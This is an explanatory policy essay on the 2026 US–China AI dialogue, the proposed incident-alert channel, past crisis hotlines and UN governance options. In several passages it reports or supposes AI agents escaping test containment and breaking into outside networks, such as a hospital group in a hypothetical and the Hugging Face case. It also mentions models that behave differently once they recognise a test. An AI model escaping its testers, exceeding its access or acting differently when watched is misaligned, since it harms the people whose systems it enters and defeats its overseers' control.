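Trump and Xi agreed to restart official talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026, but their governments described the plan differently. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed on 19 May that there would be a dialogue. In Xinhua's report, he spoke of developing and governing AI for the common welfare but did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

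Over the summer it was unclear who would lead the talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top body. They worried that a politician would again face technical experts. Meanwhile, Washington was trying to keep its best models from foreigners, and on 12 June it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two new ones, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It later lifted the order for Fable 5 but still limited Mythos 5 to approved American users.

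The job eventually went to the trade negotiators. On Sunday 20 September, Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's headquarters in Manhattan. The bank lent them the space because security for the UN General Assembly was about to close off much of midtown, Stanciuc reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026).

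Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He presented this as a means of communication, not a treaty. According to Nikkei, the Americans also planned to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Greer said that export controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment were not part of the talks. Loosening the chip controls was one of Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

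Li told reporters that the talks had been "not bad". The official Chinese account, published in China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), called them candid, in-depth and constructive. Beijing listed AI alongside trade and investment but did not publicly respond to Bessent's proposal.

Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first only under that mechanism, since the two governments had held official AI talks in Geneva more than two years earlier. AI was one subject in the eighth round of a trade negotiation that also dealt with tariffs and two new boards for trade and investment. Neither government has said how long the negotiators spent on AI.

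### What Washington and Beijing announced in September

Xi's state visit ran from 23 to 25 September. On the 24th, hours before appearing with Xi at the White House, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. At their appearance, Xi said that AI's development must always stay under human control. On the evening of the 25th, the visit still seemed to have produced nothing on AI. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) said that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement.

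Late that night the White House published a fact sheet listing two results, a new dialogue and an incident channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) summarises the American version. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight items in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | American version | Chinese version |
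|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November | In November 2026 |
| The channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The texts agree on substance, which is an improvement on Geneva. But the White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. The difference is mostly a matter of wording, since the Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general. But most specialists use "superintelligence" for a future system far beyond human ability. An official who read "SI incident" in that sense would conclude that the channel was for an event that had never happened. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams wrote their glossaries to catch this sort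 of misunderstanding.

Both governments also treated the November meeting as the "next" one, so they seem to count the September session in Manhattan as the first. Neither published an agenda or a list of participants, or named who would run the talks.

The two militaries separately promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, U.S. militaries agree to strengthen crisis communication, prevention* (2026). That text does not mention AI, but an accident with an AI-enabled weapon could easily fall under the memorandum. If an American drone boat with faulty software fired on a Chinese ship, it is not obvious which of the two lines Washington would use.

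CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from growing. The result was fairly good by the standard of July, when the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggested that the talks could create a "crisis management mechanism" with red lines, and MacCarthy and Schonander replied that this was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next phase. About ten weeks later, the governments had agreed to the line of communication, which was part of Triolo's suggestion, but not to any red lines.

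### Shenzhen and the missing November round

At a Brookings event on 6 October, Matt Sheehan and Kyle Chan hoped the November meeting would turn the talks into a regular, structured dialogue and give the governments a way to communicate about fast-moving AI incidents that cross borders. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that Chan considered both goals feasible. Sheehan also suggested technical subjects, such as how to build test environments that really contain a model and how to test systems that behave differently once they recognise a test. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought standards and guidelines were more realistic than arms control.

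Bessent gave the fullest official description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. Testing before release is close to what MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended, and is much more specific than "risks and benefits".

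On Monday 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. In September, Xiao Qian had asked governments to avoid new sanctions just before a round of talks.

Trump and Xi met three days later, on the sidelines of a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for more communication about AI's security risks and says again that AI must remain under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The Chinese account mentions an action plan for the relationship as a whole, but not the AI Dialogue or the incident channel.

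Accounts of what else the presidents agreed on come from American officials and the press. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump spoke afterwards of guardrails without explaining what they were. He had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Guardrails that aren't regulations could take many forms, such as a phone line or a shared principle.

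Bessent went further the next day. He told the broadcaster CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions that use AI, and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him at some length, and his wording changes as he goes:

- People should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
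- AI should not act on its own in "major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

A crew sends the drone from the two glossaries to hunt armoured vehicles, and software chooses the targets. Bessent's first version seems to require a person to take part in choosing each target, which would rule out weapons that the Pentagon's own directive allows after senior officials review them. Under his last version, one officer who orders an offensive satisfies the agreement, and hundreds of these drones can then attack without further approval. It is unclear which version the presidents accepted, because neither government included any of them in its written statements after the talks.

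Xi's sentence about human control may be what Bessent had in mind. But he was talking about AI in general and what the two countries should do, not about military decisions or a finished agreement. The Lima statement on nuclear weapons covered much less, but both governments published it in nearly the same words. As Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding would work.

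Both governments had promised a round of the dialogue for November, but by early December there was no public record that it had taken place as a separate session, and no participants, date or results had appeared. On 23 November Brookings held an online discussion about how the two countries were "moving forward" with the dialogue and the channel. Brookings' notice for the event, *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), does not describe such a session either.

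Officials may have met quietly, perhaps alongside the trade teams, as in September. Or the governments may regard the presidents' conversation as the promised exchange, which would fit Bessent's remark that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. Or the meeting may have been delayed. If officials did meet quietly, there could be a programme of technical work that outsiders can't see. If they didn't, the SI Dialogue has so far consisted of part of a trade negotiation and a few minutes of conversation between the presidents.

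### How the incident channel would work

The governments still have much to decide. Suppose, for example, an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes and breaks into the network of a hospital group in Chengdu.

| Step | What has to happen | What the governments have made public |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The company or the hospitals notice the intrusion | Nothing |
| Report | The company tells an office in Washington | Not which office |
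| Decision | Officials judge whether the incident is serious enough | Only general words such as "serious" |
| Alert | Someone sends a message that Beijing can recognise as genuine | That a channel will exist, but not its form |
| Receipt | Someone in Beijing reads it and tells the people who can act | Not who, or at what hours |
| Reply | Beijing confirms, asks questions and says what it is seeing | Nothing |

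The channel cannot help with the first step. During the nine days before OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own models, the US government would have had nothing to report. In such a case, it might be more useful for Beijing to ask Washington whether an American system was loose, but Bessent's public description of the channel covers only alerts, not questions.

Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. If the threshold were any break-in by a model under test, Washington would have had to alert Beijing several times in 2026, mostly about American victims, and Chinese officials might soon stop reading the alerts carefully. If it were a national security event, as Bessent proposed in September, perhaps none of those cases would have met it. The sender also decides whether an incident meets the threshold,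 and a government embarrassed by an accident will be tempted to judge it minor.

Staffing matters because when it is nine in the morning in Washington in winter, it is ten at night in Beijing. The person on duty needs enough English or Chinese to understand the alert, enough technical knowledge to see what it means, and permission to wake a senior official. Both sides also need a way to confirm that the message isn't an AI fake, a problem Colin Kahl raised among his eight proposals.

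What happens after an alert may matter most, and the governments haven't said whether the recipient must answer, may publish the message, or could use its contents to justify sanctions or criminal charges. If an alert can be used against its sender, lawyers will want to review it before it is sent, which will take up the hours the channel was supposed to save. A promise to keep alerts confidential for a fixed period would help and would require little of either government.

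Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" instead of negotiating detailed rules about what each side must disclose. The two governments could first share a little information about incidents that worry them, including ones that are already public. The Hugging Face case would be a good first exercise. Both sides can read the companies' accounts, so neither would give away a secret, and officials would find out whether their forms, translations and phone numbers worked. But using the channel only for public incidents would show little about whether anyone would use it at the start of a real emergency.

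### What happened to earlier hotlines

Washington and Beijing have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008. In several crises the difficulty has been getting someone to answer, on these lines or through other contacts.

| Crisis | Who tried to make contact | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 1999: American aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade | President Bill Clinton | President Jiang Zemin did not take a call for about a week |
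| April 2001: a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | The US ambassador and military commanders | They waited about 12 hours for a response; China held the crew for 11 days |
| October 2020 and January 2021: Chinese officers fear an American attack | General Mark Milley, the top US officer | His counterpart, Li Zuocheng, took both calls, and Milley assured him that no attack was coming |
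| February 2023: the United States shoots down a Chinese balloon | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe declined to talk |

China has also cut contacts to punish the United States. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China cancelled several series of military talks. The two countries' presidents did not agree to restore them until November 2023.

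Scholars usually say that Chinese officers stay silent because they have little authority to speak before the leadership has settled its position, and because answering quickly could commit them to something. They add that some in Beijing think reliable hotlines make American forces bolder near China's coast. Better equipment would not have resolved these concerns.

An AI alert may have better prospects than the American attempts in 1999, 2001 and 2023 to start a conversation about an event that had already angered China. A written warning that a laboratory's model has escaped is useful even if nobody replies for hours, because the recipient can start disconnecting computers. Milley's calls are the closest precedent, since he was offering information and reassurance, and they went through.

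But the American side made all four attempts in the table. The AI channel also depends on Chinese officials volunteering bad news about a Chinese laboratory, and none of these crises tested whether they would.

A more promising model is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988. Staff were on duty around the clock and exchanged written notifications in agreed formats, most of them routine messages required by arms-control treaties. This gave them constant practice, and an unusual message would have arrived through a system that both sides used every week. Kelly and colleagues similarly argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. A channel reserved for serious incidents would go unused most of the time and would do little to build that habit. Regular test messages,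 or notices about changes in how each country tests its models, would keep the channel in use.

### How the podcast's expectations held up

Hass and Edelman recorded their conversation in June, so about five and a half months of events are available to compare with it.

| Expectation | By early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Some progress by the September summit (Hass) | The governments announced a dialogue and a channel | Correct |
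| Agendas and expectations need to match beforehand (Hass) | Washington excluded chips in advance, but no shared agenda is public | Partly met |
| Cyberattacks and infrastructure are the liveliest topic (Hass) | The Americans reportedly planned to raise cyberattacks; China's list of outcomes omits them | Partly correct |
| The presidents would find bioterrorism hard to discuss (Edelman) | China's accounts of the two autumn summits do not mention it | Correct so far |
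| Progress would be uneven (Hass) | Two announcements in September, then no recorded session in November | Correct, but hard to get wrong |
| Shared vulnerability would drive the talks (both) | Washington proposed the channel after a summer of AI break-ins | Plausible |

Hass deserves credit for the first prediction because he gave a reason for it, the deadline the presidents had set themselves. Bessent made his proposal four days before they met at the White House. The same reasoning should have worked for Shenzhen, because by then the governments had named a month for the next exchange and Bessent had described what he expected from it. But the presidents met on schedule and neither government published anything about what the dialogue had done. A deadline seems to have been enough to produce an announcement, but not the work that was supposed to follow.

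It is harder to judge whether Hass's condition about preparation was met. Greer's exclusion of chips was the kind of groundwork Hass wanted, since it removed the subject that had dominated the Geneva talks. But excluding a topic that Beijing badly wanted to discuss did not mean the two sides had agreed on an agenda. Xiao complained that September that Beijing had not said publicly what it wanted from the talks. On the morning of the summit, Trump was telling the public that he wanted no change at all, while his Treasury secretary was arranging one. If the two delegations did share a set of expectations, they did not show it publicly.

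The claim in the last row is the most interesting but has the weakest evidence. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere showed that American laboratories could lose control of their models, which is the kind of vulnerability Hass had in mind. The timing is consistent with these incidents having led to the proposal, but no official has said publicly that they did, and Bessent had been talking about a protocol since May.

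The officials who negotiate tariffs ended up negotiating on AI, which neither Hass nor Edelman had foreseen. Hass had spoken of diplomatic groundwork, and Edelman had asked what happens when two leaders tell "our people" to go and talk about AI.

### Trade officials in charge

The choice has advantages. Bessent sees Trump often and can commit him to something, and He Lifeng has been close to Xi for decades and sits on the Politburo. Chan argued in October that talks need a "green light from the top" in China, which a vice premier can give. The trade teams also meet regularly and had reached their eighth round by September, so the governments added AI to a negotiation that already worked instead of waiting for a new one. The delegations were also much closer in rank than in Geneva.

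In Geneva, one delegation had experts and the other had diplomats. The delegations in Manhattan matched, partly because both had negotiators and neither was led by people who know how AI models work. Negotiators can agree that a channel should exist, but someone else has to decide what counts as an incident or compare methods for testing a model. MacCarthy and Schonander recommended pairing senior officials with technical experts, but neither government has named the experts.

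The arrangement also ties AI safety to the trade calendar. When the teams met in September, a tariff truce and China's suspension of its controls on rare-earth exports were both due to end on 10 November. The governments have since extended the truce, but only to January, according to BigGo Finance. If the tariff talks collapse, the same people will have to decide whether to keep meeting about AI while they are threatening each other's exports. They could also use one subject as leverage in the other. Greer kept chips out of the September session, but Bessent and He Lifeng deal with both AI and trade, and either could hint informally that progress on AI would be easier after a concession on chips.

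Bessent's position is awkward. On 9 September he warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Eleven days later he proposed the channel to He Lifeng. He sees no contradiction, and told CNBC that keeping people involved in military operations has nothing to do with competition. That is reasonable, but in May he had suggested that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead, and its lead has been shrinking. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores, down from 9% in May. If Bessent still believes the talks depend on an American lead, he has less reason to expect them to last.

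Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also can't deliver everything he talks about. Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department, not the Treasury, writes the chip rules, and Bessent has had to play down his differences with Lutnick over them. The armed forces answer to the president and the defence secretary, and are negotiating their own memorandum with the Chinese military. The Chinese military has a television interview with Bessent as a guide to what Washington has promised about AI in war, but nothing in writing from the Pentagon.

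Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, their fourth meeting this year. Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction will probably be pending then, as will the questions of who answers the AI channel and what would prompt them to respond.

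## What the United Nations can add to talks between two countries

The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September connects only two governments. If a model escaped from a laboratory in California and got into hospitals in Chengdu and Nairobi, Chinese officials might get a warning, but Kenyan officials would not. At the end of the Brookings podcast, Hass and Edelman raise the question of whether two powers should settle AI's security problems between themselves or whether all states should have a say.

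### An IAEA for AI

Someone told Edelman in a Geneva hallway that the world needs an IAEA for AI, which is a fairly old idea. At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a similar watchdog, according to Gabbott's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*. Guest and Williams list institutions like the IAEA among the subjects that unofficial talks could explore.

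The IAEA, which opened in 1957, helps countries use nuclear technology for electricity, medicine and farming, and checks that they don't use it to make bombs. The checks, known as safeguards, are mostly a form of accounting. A country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then weigh and sample the material, install seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the country's records. They mainly look for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb (8 kilograms for plutonium). If a plant's records show 100 kilograms of plutonium and the inspectors find 92, the country has to explain the difference. If it can't, the agency's board may report the country to the Security Council, as it did with Iran in 2006.

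This works because plutonium and highly enriched uranium are hard to make and impossible to copy. If someone stole 8 kilograms of plutonium, an inspector who checked the books could find that it was missing. The same check would find nothing wrong if someone copied an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because the original would still be there.

| What the IAEA does | Could an AI agency do it? |
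|---|---|
| Trains people and supplies equipment in poorer countries | Yes, if someone pays |
| Publishes safety standards | Yes, but testing methods for AI change much faster than reactors do |
| Passes on warnings of accidents | Yes, once someone has noticed the accident |
| Accounts for nuclear material | Not for models; possibly for advanced chips |
| Inspects sites to confirm what they are for | Partly: inspectors can see a data centre, but not what it is computing |

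Chips are the closest equivalent in AI to uranium. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that it is difficult to hide. But the same chips can train a weather model or a hacking model, and inspectors couldn't tell which without access to software that companies and armed forces want to keep secret. Colin Kahl raised this problem about military AI. A trained model can also run on far fewer chips than it took to train.

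An agency that counted chips would do most of its work in the United States and China. A UN scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

The United States and China are two of the countries over which the IAEA has least power. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers don't have to, and open only the civilian sites they choose to offer. When Washington and Moscow agreed to cut their missiles, they sent their own inspectors to each other's bases under bilateral treaties. An AI agency that copied the IAEA's terms would check every country except the two that lead in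 AI, so the nuclear precedent is a poor argument for handing the military side of the US–China problem to the UN.

The accident warnings look more promising. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant detected the radiation. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report any nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours, either directly or through the IAEA. The United States and China both belong to it. A similar convention for AI would not require inspectors or counting, and its warnings would also reach countries outside the US–China talks, such as Kenya.

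An AI warning system would be harder to run than the nuclear one, though. Detectors abroad pick up radiation, but several of the organisations that AI models broke into in 2026 hadn't noticed the break-ins. A warning to 193 governments about an unpatched software flaw would also soon reach criminals, so it would have to leave out the details until the flaw was patched.

### Speed

The UN's timetable supports Edelman's doubt that international organisations can keep up with AI. Governments promised a global dialogue on AI in September 2024, created it in August 2025 and held it in July 2026, and they plan to decide on "common understandings" in 2027. One of the co-chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, told reporters that preparing the two-day meeting took 248 days (the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*). By comparison, Trump and Xi announced an incident channel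 about four months after agreeing on talks.

The channel has been announced, but there is no public sign that anyone has used it. The UN can be quick when its members want it to be. Governments finished the convention on nuclear accidents in five months because Chernobyl had frightened them, but nothing that happened with AI in 2026 seems to have frightened them as much.

### Who is in the room

Edelman's other doubt is about companies. In an *intergovernmental* process, states negotiate and decide, generally without companies or civil society groups. A *multi-stakeholder* process includes companies, engineers, academics and campaigners alongside governments.

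Internet governance has used both approaches. ICANN, a non-profit in California, coordinates website names, and governments only advise it. In the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, states make the decisions. When the ITU revised a telecommunications treaty in Dubai in 2012, 89 countries signed, including China. The United States and many of its allies refused, partly because they feared that governments would gain more control over the internet. Edelman, who credits the multi-stakeholder approach with keeping the internet open, is defending a long-standing American position.

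His argument is stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, because private companies build the leading models. Officials who want to know how a model got out of a test have to ask the company that ran the test, which has the logs. Without the company in the room, they have only a second-hand account to discuss. But a company that takes part helps write rules it will have to obey, and it has a commercial interest in weak rules or in ones its smaller rivals can't afford.

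Including companies in the talks also changes the balance between countries. Most of the big AI developers are American or Chinese, so inviting them would add few participants from Africa or Latin America. According to a 2024 article on China-US Focus, Beijing wanted a stronger UN role partly to stop American technology companies, or the American government, from having a decisive influence.

Edelman's objection applies equally to the official US–China talks. Neither government has said that companies will take part in the SI Dialogue, and both have described the incident channel as a line between governments.

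Companies do join some high-level discussions by invitation. In June 2026, France brought executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others to a working lunch with the leaders of the G7, a group of rich democracies. In July, the ITU helped launch a commission of about 44 people, including heads of state and executives from companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. Invitations let the host choose which companies take part, which is less fair than a general rule but much quicker to arrange.

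### Two days in July

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, combined the two approaches. Companies, academics and campaigners could speak, but only states will decide on the common understandings. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) puts attendance at more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries. By either count, many governments that had never had a say in AI policy took part.

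The scientific panel, 40 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report. Bengio and Ressa declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. When a journalist asked whether there would be a joint statement, the other co-chair of the Dialogue, Egriselda López of El Salvador, pointed instead to a summary that the co-chairs would write and to an online hub where governments and organisations can list projects they already run.

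According to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, that summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence": AI has great promise along with risks; gaps in computing power and skills determine who benefits; human rights matter, above all the protection of children; and nobody can govern AI alone. Almost any government could accept these points. They don't cover conflict between states or include a proposal for an agency with inspectors.

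The more than 1,500 written submissions made before the meeting showed a sharper difference. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with equipment, training and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first.

The Group of 77 (2026), a coalition of developing countries that speaks jointly with China, explained why in its statement. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and argued that rules cannot succeed if only the most technologically capable countries shape them. It expects the next divide to be about who can develop, govern and adapt the technology, not just who can use it. This expands on the complaint Edelman had heard, that some countries are "receivers, not givers of the rules". But the group asked mainly for training, financing, technology transfer and computing capacity.

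Its members don't agree on everything. EJIL: Talk! notes that the joint statement never mentions human rights, although Uruguay, which delivered it, mentions them in its own statement. The article also found very little in the governments' statements about a forum that could stop AI from becoming a danger to peace or security.

Talks between the two powers and talks among all states mostly address different problems. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and the official US–China talks deal with weapons, accidents and hackers, while most governments came to Geneva to ask for computers and training. The two processes compete mainly where a US–China agreement would restrict what other countries can use.

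### Washington and Beijing that summer

The United States sent Katie Strickland, a White House science adviser, who stressed AI adoption, economic growth and liberty. The low-key presence fit what American officials had been saying for months. In a 2025 statement to the UN, the United States called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive", and in February 2026 the White House adviser Michael Kratsios told a summit in New Delhi that "we totally reject global governance of AI", according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

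The American position leaves some room for the UN. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, repeated that the White House was very sceptical of supranational bodies. But he said the administration was discussing whether to coordinate with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, and had not decided how (Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026)). A system for reporting accidents would suit that kind of coordination much better than an agency that sets rules.

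China took nearly the opposite position in Geneva. Ambassador Jia Guide wanted the UN to be the main channel and said countries should be free to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides", according to *China’s Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Beijing gives up little by taking this position while the Dialogue cannot bind anyone, and the position appeals to countries that buy Chinese technology.

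Each power also gathered its own group of partners. At a summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, ten countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, bringing its membership to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there on the opportunities of AI. Three weeks later in Shanghai, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026) describes as the first intergovernmental AI body. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai, so China is building its own institution while calling the UN the main channel.

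Specialists convened by Brookings that July thought the Shanghai agreement was more about appearances than commitments, and noted that no Western countries and few African ones had joined. They were about as critical of Pax Silica, which has no public roadmap, and some worried that the two groups would entrench a division of the world into two camps.

Smaller countries are resisting that division, or at least hedging. El Salvador joined Pax Silica less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the UN meeting. Kazakhstan joined at the same time, and in July its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, went to Shanghai for the Chinese conference, according to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026).

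### Do norms spread from two countries?

Meserole modeled the dialogue on nuclear norms, which he believed had formed between two powers and then spread. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is good evidence for this. In August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament committee in Geneva. It opened for signature the next year, and about 190 countries eventually joined.

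It is also good evidence for the worry about rule by two. The treaty let countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and barred other members from building any. India called this discriminatory, stayed out and built its own. The countries without nuclear weapons that joined won concessions in return, including help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many of them think the nuclear powers have broken that promise.

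The cyber agreements of 2015 show that two countries can take norms from international groups and also supply norms to them. Washington and Beijing took up voluntary norms for states from the UN's experts. The two presidents also promised not to steal trade secrets, and less than two months later the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, adopted a version of that promise, though the original did not hold for long.

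CNAS (2024) made a more limited claim than Meserole's, that serious talks between the two countries could help to unblock international efforts such as the UN's. This seems right, mainly because either country can block those efforts. The specialists at the July meeting expected little from the UN General Assembly unless the two countries first cooperated on particular problems.

Chinese officials and scholars deny that they want a duopoly. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao said that AI is "not the exclusive preserve of major powers" (China Daily (2026)). In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao writes that cooperation between the two countries is not meant to create a "G2", a world run by two governments. He argues that this cooperation reflects the responsibilities that come with their technology, industry and influence, and that no framework can work without both countries.

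There is no reason to doubt Sun's sincerity, but his plan still has the two countries write the first draft. They would take the principle of human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, and then to the UN. He would also extend the principle to other strategic weapons, with work on the definitions starting in track II talks. Other governments would see a text after American and Chinese experts had agreed on its definitions. Sun also has the order partly wrong on the nuclear principle. Britain and France publicly accepted it in 2022, two years before China did, so Russia is the only one of the three countries he names that still has to be persuaded.

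Other countries' absence from the talks hardly matters for the nuclear principle, since a country without nuclear weapons loses nothing when those that have them keep people in charge of them. It would matter for open-source AI. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that their companies would stop releasing their strongest models for anyone to download, in order to keep them away from terrorists. That might be a sensible precaution, but it would also take away models that a university in Nairobi can run on its own machines without paying an American company, and Kenya would have had no say in the decision. The July specialists thought China had done more for poorer countries by releasing such models than through its diplomatic commitments.

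The nuclear treaty suggests how the UN could help with an agreement like that. At the UN, other countries could ask for something in exchange, such as supervised access to the restricted models, or the computing power and training that the Group of 77 requested. They would be more likely to cooperate with a restriction they had bargained over, and the two powers would need their cooperation because a company in a third country could otherwise release a similar model.

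The next opportunity is the Dialogue's second session, in New York in May 2027, when states are supposed to agree on their common understandings. If the incident channel is working by then, the United States and China could offer its alert format to all other states. The General Assembly has not yet authorised a third session.
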